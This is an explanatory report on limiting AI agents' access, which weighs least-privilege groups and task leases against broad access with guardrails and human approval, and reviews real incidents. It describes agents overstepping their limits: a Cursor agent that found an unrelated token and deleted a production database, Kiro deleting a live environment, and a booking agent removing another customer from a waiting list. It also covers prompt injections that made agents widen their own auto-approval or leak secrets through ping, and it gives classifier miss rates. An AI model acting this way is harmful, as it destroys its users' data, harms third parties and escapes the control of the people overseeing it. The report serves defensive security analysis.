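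Repeated requests also use more of an agent's budget. In a short simulation, a hijacked coding assistant asks for one private code repository after another. It gets eight, doesn't have enough budget for the ninth, and loses access to all eight about 18 minutes after the first. It also tries twice to publish the code, but the ceiling blocks both attempts. The ceiling prevents the leak, while the budget only limits how much code the assistant can read. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a budget limits exposure, not harm, since an agent can disclose a secret in seconds.

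The simulation uses numbers chosen to illustrate the design, and nobody has tested the elastic least privilege proposal in the field. Its guarantees hold only if the system that issues the leases also issues every credential the agent can reach, which would be hard at a company with passwords in old configuration files. A hijacked agent could also use up the whole budget on purpose and stop legitimate work.

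The design assumes that agents will choose access that uses fewer points if they can see how many each option uses. In the tool-choice tests by Parkinson and colleagues, labels showing each tool's privilege mostly just delayed the use of powerful tools. The labels reduced early use by up to 19.3 percentage points. A control note giving each tool's response time didn't reduce it, so the agents were responding to the information about privilege. The tests had no points budget, so it is still unclear whether an agent that could run out of points would behave better.

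The proposed system suggests that an agent's owner permanently add any extra permission the agent keeps requesting and remove any baseline permission it never uses. A company could apply this idea to its groups without adopting the rest of the design.

### Groups as the outer limit

A system that sets permissions task by task relies on a description, a plan or a language model's rules, and an attacker may be able to influence any of them. A group's permissions don't depend on the task's text. If a supplier's email tricks the classifier into granting permission to release payments, the invoice agent still can't release any, because its group doesn't have that permission. The company can combine the limits described so far:

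access during a task = group's permissions ∩ user's permissions ∩ task's permissions

Groups also block little legitimate work. Fewer than 1% of Noyan's tasks (5 of 600) needed a permission outside their department's ceiling, whereas the classifier withheld a needed permission from about 21% of test tasks. A company can therefore enforce groups from the first day and introduce task limits more cautiously. Noyan describes an observe-only mode, in which the system records what it would have refused but still allows it. A few weeks of these records would show the company how often its own tasks would fail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends judging such systems on wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks they prevent.

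Progent's fixed policies, which an organisation writes once for all tasks, are a version of the outer limit. A task's own rules can't restore an action that the fixed policies forbid, but they also can't remove one that the fixed policies explicitly allow. A company that wants task limits to work should therefore use the fixed policies mainly to forbid actions, and leave most permissions to the task's rules.

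Permissions are also easier to review together when agents are in groups. Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) shows how permissions that look harmless on their own can combine across agents. One agent may be unable to read sensitive data but able to approve another agent's access to it, or may write to a folder from which another agent takes instructions. A system that sets permissions for one agent's task can easily miss these combinations. Parisel proposes mapping which agents can influence each other before the company deploys them. Such a map is easier to keep accurate if agents belong to a few stable groups than if their access changes every minute.

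Task limits add more protection for some agents than for others. They could remove 15 of the general-purpose finance agent's 20 permissions at any given moment, which may justify some failed tasks. The invoice agent does the same job all day and its group has only 5 permissions, so a classifier has little to remove and could still make mistakes. For that agent, the company could leave the 4 reading permissions in place and grant the permission to draft a payment separately for each invoice. Each grant would last a few minutes and cover only the supplier and maximum amount in the purchase order.

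## The case for broad access with guardrails and human approval

Limits based on groups, users or tasks all require someone to decide what access an AI agent needs. Some organisations find this too much work for general-purpose agents, so they give these agents broad access and try to control how the agents use it.

Suppose the fictional company's finance director asks a general-purpose agent why profits fell in May. The agent might start with the ledger, notice high freight costs, look through the shipping contracts and then check the warehouse's overtime records. The director couldn't have listed these systems beforehand, because finding out which ones mattered was part of the task. An agent limited to the ledger would have reported only that freight costs rose.

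### Why access policies are hard to write

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An Android app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can choose the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can check that choice against the code. A general-purpose agent has no fixed code to check, because it can do the work of many different programs. Its developer doesn't know what task it will be given, and the user who types the request may know nothing about security.

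In one example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. The user then asks for a summary of the issue. The agent doesn't need the comment box for this, so its permissions should change. But it has now read the issue, and any instructions a stranger put there could influence the new permissions. Erasing the agent's memory before setting them is safer, but the agent loses what it has learned.

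Christodorescu and colleagues consider least privilege a necessary defence and don't conclude that agents should have broad access. They suggest that language models could help write policies by asking users what they mean. The difficulty is much smaller for the invoice agent, and a company doesn't need to predict an agent's tasks to forbid it from changing permissions or deleting logs.

### Work that stalls

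The practical argument for broad access is that narrow permissions interrupt work. Noyan's classifier, for example, withheld a needed permission from about a fifth of test tasks. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval before every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, this meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* started an agent at 10 p.m., and with fewer interruptions it had produced three sets of code changes for review by 5 a.m.

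Slow approval can also make a company less secure. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on AWS's interviews with 154 executives. Some of their organisations took a month to approve two-week experiments, and some teams stopped asking for approval. When that happens, a company has agents whose access its security staff don't know about, which is worse than broad access they can monitor.

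Companies may also not know the right limits until they have used the agent. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that organisations find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt a useful workflow. They plan to tighten access once they understand the agent better, "but that day rarely comes".

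### What holds the risk down instead

People use "guardrails" to mean both instructions that the model should follow and separate software that checks its actions. An agent can't ignore software that holds its request until a check is complete, the way it can ignore an instruction.

| Control | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | The agent's own compliance | The agent misunderstands them, or a prompt injection overrides them |
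| A second model that checks actions | Software outside the agent | The second model misjudges an action |
| Human approval | Software outside the agent that waits for a person's answer | The person approves without looking |
| Logging | The systems the agent uses, if the agent can't edit their logs | The log records the harm but doesn't prevent it |
| Undoing changes | Backups that the agent can't alter | A backup can't recall leaked data or a payment |

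Human approval counts as a guardrail outside the agent only if software enforces it. If the agent is merely told to "ask before deleting anything", it may not follow the instruction. The agent also mustn't be able to change the approval settings. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on the coding agent Amp in which a prompt injection made the agent add commands to the list of those it could run without asking.

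Someone also has to decide which actions need approval, so requiring approval only partly avoids the problem of writing policies. Claude Code used to require approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not for "ping", which normally tests a connection. A researcher showed that a hidden instruction could make the agent use ping to leak secrets.

A control that depends on a model's judgement is weak against someone who can keep trying. If a check stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

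1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Anthropic's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts with a second model, limits such retries. It stops the agent or hands control back to a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. In one case, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full administrative control, which the second model blocked.

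Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly. For example, it took a request to "clean up" some proposed code changes as permission to overwrite their history.

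Being able to undo an agent's changes limits the damage from a mistake but doesn't make one less likely. If the invoice agent deletes part of the ledger, a company with hourly backups loses at most an hour's entries. Rubrik Zero Labs, part of a company that sells recovery tools, found that many organisations wanted to be able to roll back agents' actions, but none had put this in place.

### What companies say they rely on

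Illumio commissioned a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, which it published in October 2026. It sells tools that restrict which systems can connect to each other, so it benefits if companies worry about what agents can access. Zorz and Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, report these results:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Let AI make decisions or take actions that needed human approval a year earlier | 70% |
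| Claim visibility into how AI accesses data and systems | 84% |
| Can see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |
| Deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards | 62% |
| Had at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year | 76% |
| Say limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat | 69% |
| Named explicitly defined permitted actions as one of their two main controls | 25% |

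Explicitly defined permitted actions came last among the controls respondents could choose, while guardrails built into the AI, human oversight and containment outside the AI ranked near the top. The three-quarters of companies that didn't rank explicit limits among their top two controls may still have them. Containment also limits what an agent can access, so companies are not relying on the model's compliance alone.

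The auditing figure is more worrying. A company that gives an agent broad access and plans to correct its mistakes afterwards has to know what the agent did, and about half of these companies don't fully know. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a similar problem, found in research by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

The 76% includes both real breaches and warning signs. In the largest category Lagonsin gives (35%), AI recommended something that would have created a security risk if followed. Narrower permissions wouldn't have prevented that, but they might have stopped agents from connecting to systems without security approval (26%), accessing data they shouldn't have reached (24%) or taking unauthorised actions (24%). The published figures don't show whether companies with explicit limits had fewer of these problems.

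In a different survey, covered in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026), 77% of companies hesitated to let AI act without human approval, so the 70% doesn't mean that companies are comfortable with full autonomy. Many still count on a person to stop a bad action.

### Whether people catch dangerous requests

Parkinson and colleagues mention that users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. The figure is for Claude Code and comes from Anthropic's March 2026 account of how it built auto mode. Anthropic attributes this rate to approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the share at 97% in August.

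A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review requests carefully. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve those 97, so the test is whether people refuse the dangerous ones.

Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

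Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it sells the product that did better. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But even if engineers doing their own work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

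Reports from real users also suggest that approval often fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do (some reports involved both problems). For example, a prompt might show a routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script will do.

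People treated permission requests this way before AI agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites older studies that found that few phone users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested, and that people tended to accept familiar-looking consent boxes.

### Asking less often

Defenders of human approval reply that these prompts came too often and gave too little information, and that people do better when asked only about irreversible actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action, and that requests with lasting consequences could require extra confirmation.

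There is some evidence that users review an agent's plans more carefully than its individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of plans. Approving a plan takes one decision instead of dozens, and a plan is easier to understand than a command. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. However, users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they have noticed a danger.

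The experiment with paid testers supports the reply only in part. Testers did better before they had seen many prompts, but even early in a session they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Asking less often is therefore unlikely to be enough unless the prompts also explain the consequences. The experiment didn't test prompts that were both rare and explained the consequences.

Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new ones. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Relying on interruption may work well for a long coding task, but a payment that takes half a second finishes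 before anyone can stop it.

Approval fatigue could affect the invoice agent too. It handles 10,000 invoices a year, so someone in finance has to release about 40 payments every working day. Only nine drafts a year are bad, so that person sees one about every six weeks and could easily release it out of habit. The accounting system could put large payments and payments to suppliers with new bank details in a separate queue, and show the old and new details side by side. If this queue held two payments a day, the person would have time to phone each supplier.

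### When broad access may be reasonable

Whether broad access is worthwhile depends on how much work narrow permissions would stall, and on how much harm remains after the other controls:

remaining harm per year = (dangerous attempts per year) × (share the checks miss) × (loss after recovery)

Suppose narrow permissions would stall 1,000 of a general-purpose agent's tasks each year, at €20 each in staff time, or €20,000 in total. With broad access, the agent attempts one action a year that would cost €200,000, and an automatic check misses 17% of such actions. The expected loss is 0.17 × €200,000 = €34,000 a year, so narrow permissions are cheaper. If good backups reduce the cost of such an action to €50,000, the expected loss falls to €8,500 a year, and broad access is cheaper.

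These figures are invented, but they show why the ability to recover matters so much. Backups help with a deleted ledger but not with leaked salaries, so the same company could reasonably give an agent broad access to one system and not another.

Broad access is easiest to justify in a disposable test environment, where almost any loss is recoverable. The fictional company could build a copy of its accounting system with invented suppliers and give an agent all 300 permissions there. The copy should contain no real data or credentials for other systems, have no connection to those systems, and take only minutes to rebuild.

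The company has to enforce that separation through the network and the credentials, because an agent can be wrong about which environment it is in. One common honest mistake Anthropic lists is an agent treating a resource as a test copy when other people are using it. Broad access would be unreasonable if the test environment contained even one forgotten password for the real accounting system, or a copy of last month's real invoices, which someone might add to make the test more realistic.

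Outside a test environment, broad access is hard to defend if the agent reads messages from strangers and can send data out, if it can do something irreversible without a separate check, or if nobody can reconstruct what it did. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even with auto mode on.

A test can also provide the list of permissions that was hard to write in advance. The company could log which permissions the agent uses over a month of typical tasks and base the agent's group on those. It should set a date for tightening access before the test begins, so that the change doesn't depend on someone finding the time.

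## What incidents show about access and agent behaviour

After an AI agent does damage, people tend to blame either the access it had or the way it behaved. If the access was at fault, the company should narrow the agent's permissions. If the behaviour was at fault, the company should use a better model, give clearer instructions or check the agent's actions more closely.

An agent's access and its behaviour can both be causes of the same incident. Suppose the fictional company's invoice agent deletes part of the ledger. This wouldn't have happened if the agent's account couldn't delete entries, or if the agent had stuck to its job. One way to assess an incident is to imagine changing only the access or only the behaviour, and ask whether the harm would still have occurred.

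### Amazon's Kiro outage

Kiro is an AI coding tool that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro had been involved in an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

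The Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. Changes like these normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't need it.

Amazon disputes the cause, attributing the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, the tool customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems, the live systems that customers use. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give a duration, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources.

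Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, and the newspaper's account also includes broad permissions, but they disagree about whether the AI mattered. In Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon calls the AI's involvement a "coincidence". Ordinary software can cause outages too, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for a more serious 15-hour outage two months earlier.

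The misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted it, but most would hesitate to delete a running system in order to change it. If the newspaper's account is right, either a narrower role or a more cautious agent would probably have prevented the outage. Amazon had good reason to fix the access, but calling Kiro's involvement a "coincidence" overstates the case.

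Amazon's statements don't make clear what happened to the approval step. Amazon says Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, so either someone had changed that setting or an engineer approved the deletion. If an engineer approved it, the prompt failed as it did with most of Anthropic's paid testers. The Stack points out that Amazon also didn't specify who counts as a "peer" in its new reviews. If a peer can be a second agent on the same model, the review would be a weak check.

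The Financial Times reported a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements can be true if something went wrong outside AWS.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages at Amazon's online shop. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. It said the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user error have "broader impact than it should have". Amazon again blamed access and system design, which are the parts it can fix most directly.

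### PocketOS and the forgotten token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. During a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.

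The agent needed a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full control of the Railway account. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume contained the production data and its backups.

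The deletion almost certainly happened on Friday 24 April 2026. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates Crane's post to Saturday 25 April, and Crane wrote that the deletion had happened the previous afternoon. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* also gives 24 April. An article in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but the 25th was a Saturday.

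On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. Crane restored it and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the remaining data.

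Railway later recovered the database. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, giving the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data back. Leib reports that Crane confirmed the data had been restored. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site whether or not a customer sets up its own, but the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in its interface. PocketOS lost a weekend and a great deal of work, but apparently no data.

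Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the interface now has the same 48-hour delay. Abdelwahab says Railway also delays deleting the backups.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says every Railway token is "effectively root" and customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, but admits that Railway didn't make it obvious which to choose. Both could be largely right, because the tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a token works, whereas Crane wanted a limit on what it can do. A token for the staging environment alone would have protected the production data. But if Crane needed to manage domains in production,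 a token limited to production might still have been able to delete the storage there.

The agent's behaviour was also clearly at fault, because nobody had asked it to delete anything. It had been told not to run destructive commands unless asked, although the rule it later quoted was about commands for managing code. When Crane asked why it had done so, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This account is weak evidence of why it acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation afterwards even if it is wrong. The missing request and the deletion itself are much better evidence that the agent was at fault.

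This case also shows why access and behaviour are hard to separate. PocketOS hadn't given the token to the agent for this task. The agent extended its own access by searching the files it could read. An agent's reach includes every working credential it can find, including ones the company didn't mean it to use. If the invoice agent can open a folder where an administrator has saved a password, its 5 permissions could become 300, and a review of its group would show nothing wrong. The models that Yang and colleagues tested similarly turned to more powerful tools after ordinary errors, but the researchers had given them those tools.

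### Vercel and Context AI

An AI agent can also create a risk without doing anything wrong. In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed that an attacker had broken into some of its internal systems through an AI product that one of its employees used.

The product was a workspace from a company called Context AI, in which AI agents could build documents and act in a user's other applications. According to Context AI's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Together, the two companies' statements describe the attack as follows:

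1. In March 2026, an attacker got into Context AI's cloud environment and probably stole OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users.
2. The attacker used one of the tokens to enter Vercel's Google Workspace, which companies use for email and documents.
3. The attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and then the employee's Vercel account.
4. From there, the attacker reached an internal Vercel environment and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and keys.

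Vercel (2026) confirms that the attack began at Context AI, but its bulletin doesn't mention the "Allow All" grant. Context AI says that Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" such a broad grant. Context AI has an interest in drawing attention to those settings, because the thief took the tokens from Context AI's systems. The evidence for the grant is therefore first-hand but comes only from Context AI.

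The attacker used the token directly, so better behaviour by the agent would have made no difference. A narrower grant would have given the attacker less access, but neither statement explains exactly how the token led to control of the employee's account, so it is hard to say how narrow the grant needed to be. A token that could only create new presentations would probably have been useless to the attacker, while one that could read all the employee's email might have been enough.

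Another limit did help once the attacker was inside. Vercel lets customers mark environment variables as sensitive, so that nobody can read the values back. The attacker read unmarked variables, and Vercel told affected customers to replace any passwords or keys stored in those variables. Vercel found that the breach had affected a limited group of customers, and later identified a few more accounts.

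### The gym's waiting list

An incident at an Australian gym bears on whether an agent can do harm with only an ordinary user's access. It happened in April, according to *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, SigmaLive's copy of a BBC report, and ABC News reported it on 10 August 2026. A man whom ABC News called Andrew asked his AI assistant to book his morning classes. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use a person's accounts and applications. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

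Andrew then asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent removed the person in first place and told Andrew he had gone from fourth to third. The agent described the removal as a test that "actually went through". When Andrew asked it to put the person back, it said it couldn't.

The evidence for this case is weaker than for the others because it relies heavily on Andrew's account. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, which made many readers suspicious. He also declined a BBC interview and deleted his blog post about the incident. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) treats the case as an example of specification gaming, but it was responding to the ABC report and doesn't mention an investigation of its own.

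If the account is accurate, the agent did harm without an administrator's account or a stolen token. The booking system didn't check whether customers were cancelling their own place or someone else's, so any customer could remove any other, although the gym had never meant to allow this. Delegated access can limit an agent to what its user is able to do, but that may be more than the user is supposed to do. This is why Saltzer and Schroeder wanted systems to check every access to every object.

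People could have exploited the same flaw before AI agents existed. Niusha Shafiabady, a computing professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI had found an existing vulnerability faster than a person would. A missing check may be fairly harmless while customers only press the buttons in an app, but it becomes more dangerous when their agents can try requests the app never offers.

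The agent's behaviour mattered more here than in the other cases, because neither Andrew nor his agent could repair the gym's system. A more careful agent would have told Andrew that it could move him up only by removing someone else. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading companies will usually refuse to do this kind of thing. Such a refusal would protect the gym from Andrew's agent, but not from a customer who chose a less careful model.

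### Which controls would have helped

The table gives a judgement, based on the published accounts, of what each control would probably have done if the organisation had set it up properly.

| Control | Kiro | PocketOS | Vercel and Context AI | Gym booking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity and group for the agent | Prevented it, if the group couldn't delete live environments | Little effect alone, because the agent found another token | Little effect on a token an employee had granted | None, because the gym's system didn't enforce its own limits |
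| Scoped token | Prevented it, if the token excluded deletion | Prevented it, if the token covered only domains or staging | Reduced or prevented it | None, for the same reason |
| Task-level permission | Prevented it, if the task didn't include deletion | Prevented it only if no other credentials were within reach | Reduced it, if the token had expired before the theft | Little, unless the gym's system enforced it |
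| Approval | Could have prevented it, if the reviewer understood the change | Could have prevented it, if Railway had required it | Could have prevented the grant, but not use of the stolen token | Could have prevented it, if the prompt mentioned the other customer |
| Separate backups | Might have shortened the outage | Greatly reduced it, if PocketOS could restore them at once | None, because backups can't recall leaked secrets | Could have helped the gym restore the waiting list |

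A scoped token would have helped in three of the four cases, but only if the scope excluded the damaging action. Limiting where the token worked would not have protected PocketOS if the token still covered production. Kiro may have needed permission to change the environment, and that permission often includes deletion unless someone explicitly excludes it.

A separate group offers limited protection, mainly because two of the incidents involved a token outside the agent's normal account. The group would have protected PocketOS only if the company had also kept the agent away from the developer's files, for example by running it in a sandbox. The company could then have given the agent a staging token while keeping the domain token out of its reach.

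Crane argues that hosting companies should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete itself, such as entering a code sent to a phone. If only the coding tool requires approval, an agent can bypass it by reaching the hosting company another way. Businesses seldom delete production databases, so this confirmation would also cause much less approval fatigue than a prompt for every command.

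Railway's 48-hour delay helps even when nobody predicts the mistake or notices it beforehand. It would have made the PocketOS deletion easy to reverse, even with the same token and the same agent. Somebody still has to notice the loss within two days, but missing reservations are hard for a car rental company to overlook for that long.

A company that uses an agent can't set some of these controls itself. AWS could correct its own role, but PocketOS depended on the tokens and deletion rules that Railway offered. Vercel could have stopped its employees from granting broad access to outside applications, but it couldn't secure Context AI's systems. Before connecting an agent to a supplier, a company should therefore find out whether the supplier can limit a token to specific operations and how it handles deletions.

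### Why these cases can't give a rate

Broad access played a part in three of these four incidents, but it doesn't follow that broad access makes an agent three times as likely to cause harm. That would require knowing how many agents have broad access and never cause trouble. A comparison needs two rates:

incident rate = number of incidents ÷ number of agents in use

Suppose newspapers report four incidents, three involving agents with broad access and one involving an agent with narrow access. The table shows how much riskier broad access would be if different shares of agents had it (the shares are invented).

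| Share of all agents with broad access | Calculation | Risk with broad access, compared with narrow |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (3 ÷ 25) ÷ (1 ÷ 75) | 9 times as high |
| 75% | (3 ÷ 75) ÷ (1 ÷ 25) | The same |
| 90% | (3 ÷ 90) ÷ (1 ÷ 10) | A third as high |

The same four incidents are therefore consistent with broad access being very dangerous, irrelevant or even protective. People who pick cases to illustrate a dispute about access also tend to choose ones in which access mattered, so the count of three out of four is even less informative.

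Incidents that become public are also unusual, because severe incidents attract attention even if they are rare. Crane's post got more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, partly because the loss was so dramatic. If a narrow role had stopped Kiro from deleting the environment, the result would have been an error message, and no newspaper would have written about it. Collections of incidents therefore seldom include cases where limits worked.

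Companies also have reasons to say little about their failures. The Stack notes that AWS publishes a full review of only about one incident a year. But in the summer of 2026, several AI companies announced that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. Andrew Kay of Illumio told Information Age that these disclosures were responsible but also advertised how capable the models were.

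Incident databases collect reports of failures but don't count uneventful work, so they don't solve the problem. They can also go out of date. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss", although PocketOS recovered its data.

Amazon can calculate a rate more easily than outsiders can. According to Engadget, it set a goal for 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week, so the tool has presumably made a very large number of changes without causing an outage. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test this, it would have to compare the mistake rates of similar changes made with and without AI. Its published reply on the December outage doesn't include these figures.

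A single incident can show that a safeguard can fail, but not how often. Crane was using a leading model with written safety rules, so the PocketOS deletion shows that these don't reliably protect a production database. A company that wants to know how often they fail with its own agents has to log all the agents' work, including the tasks that went well and the actions that its systems refused.

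## Whether scoped permissions reduce incidents

Testing whether scoped permissions reduce incidents requires comparing organisations that use them with organisations that don't, including those that had no incidents. The most direct comparison comes from Teleport, which sells access-control software. In December 2025, a market research firm working for Teleport interviewed 205 security and platform leaders by telephone. They worked at organisations with 500 to more than 10,000 employees, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* reports that they were in the United States.

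In Teleport's *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey*, published in February 2026, 76% of organisations with over-privileged AI systems had experienced or suspected an AI-related incident, compared with 17% of those that kept to least privilege.

Teleport describes the over-privileged group as organisations whose AI systems have more access than they need. But the access question it describes asked how the AI's privileges compare with those a person would get for the same task. In reply, 51% said the AI had slightly more access and 19% said significantly more. Teleport doesn't give the exact wording or explain how it sorted the answers into two groups.

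The difference matters because people often have more access than they need. If an agent's access is compared with a person's, an invoice agent with all of an accounts clerk's permissions would count as having least privilege, even though it needs only a few of them.

The survey also covers AI tools other than agents. Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure includes chat tools that search company documents and software that detects incidents. 79% of the organisations were only "exploring or deploying" agentic AI.

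Teleport split the same organisations in several other ways:

| What Teleport compared | Higher incident rate | Lower incident rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access given to AI | 76% (over-privileged) | 17% (least privilege) | 59 points |
| Industry, highest and lowest of seven | 84% (financial services) | 36% (media and entertainment) | 48 points |
| Confidence in the AI deployment | 72% (confident) | 33% (neutral or not confident) | 39 points |
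| Use of static credentials | 67% (high) | 47% (low) | 20 points |

Static credentials are passwords, keys and long-lived tokens that keep working until someone changes them. Teleport suggests that they lead to over-privileged AI, but its figures link them to incidents, not to how much access the AI had. InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* describes the gap in incident rates as a 20% increase, but a rise from 47% to 67% is 20 percentage points, or about 43%.

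### What "4.5 times" means

In its press release, Teleport (2026) writes that companies with excessive permissions have "4.5x more security incidents", and InfoQ repeats the claim. Dividing 76% by 17% gives about 4.5, but these survey figures are shares of organisations that had at least one incident, so an organisation with 50 incidents counts the same as an organisation with one.

Suppose each group has 100 organisations (the numbers of incidents per organisation are invented). If the 76 over-privileged organisations with incidents had one each, and the 17 least-privilege organisations with incidents had five each, the least-privilege group would have more incidents in total, 85 compared with 76.

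The true ratio could also be higher than 4.5. If incidents happen at random and at a steady rate, the share of organisations with at least one is:

share = 1 − e^(−m)

A 76% share gives an average of about 1.43 incidents per organisation, and a 17% share gives about 0.19, so the over-privileged group would have had more than seven times as many incidents per organisation. The survey data don't show which of these possibilities is correct.

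The figures also leave out severity and time. A deleted database and a wrong setting that someone fixed in five minutes each count as one incident. Teleport does not say over what period the incidents occurred, so an organisation that has used AI for three years has had more time to have an incident than one that started last month.

### Reconstructing the two groups

Teleport doesn't publish the size of the two groups, but the overall incident rate gives a good idea of it. In the whole sample, 35% had a confirmed incident and another 24% suspected one, for a total of 59%. The calculation below is a reconstruction. It assumes that the two groups include all 205 organisations and that Teleport counted incidents the same way throughout. If x is the share of organisations in the over-privileged group:

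0.76x + 0.17(1 − x) = 0.59

x = 0.42 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 0.71

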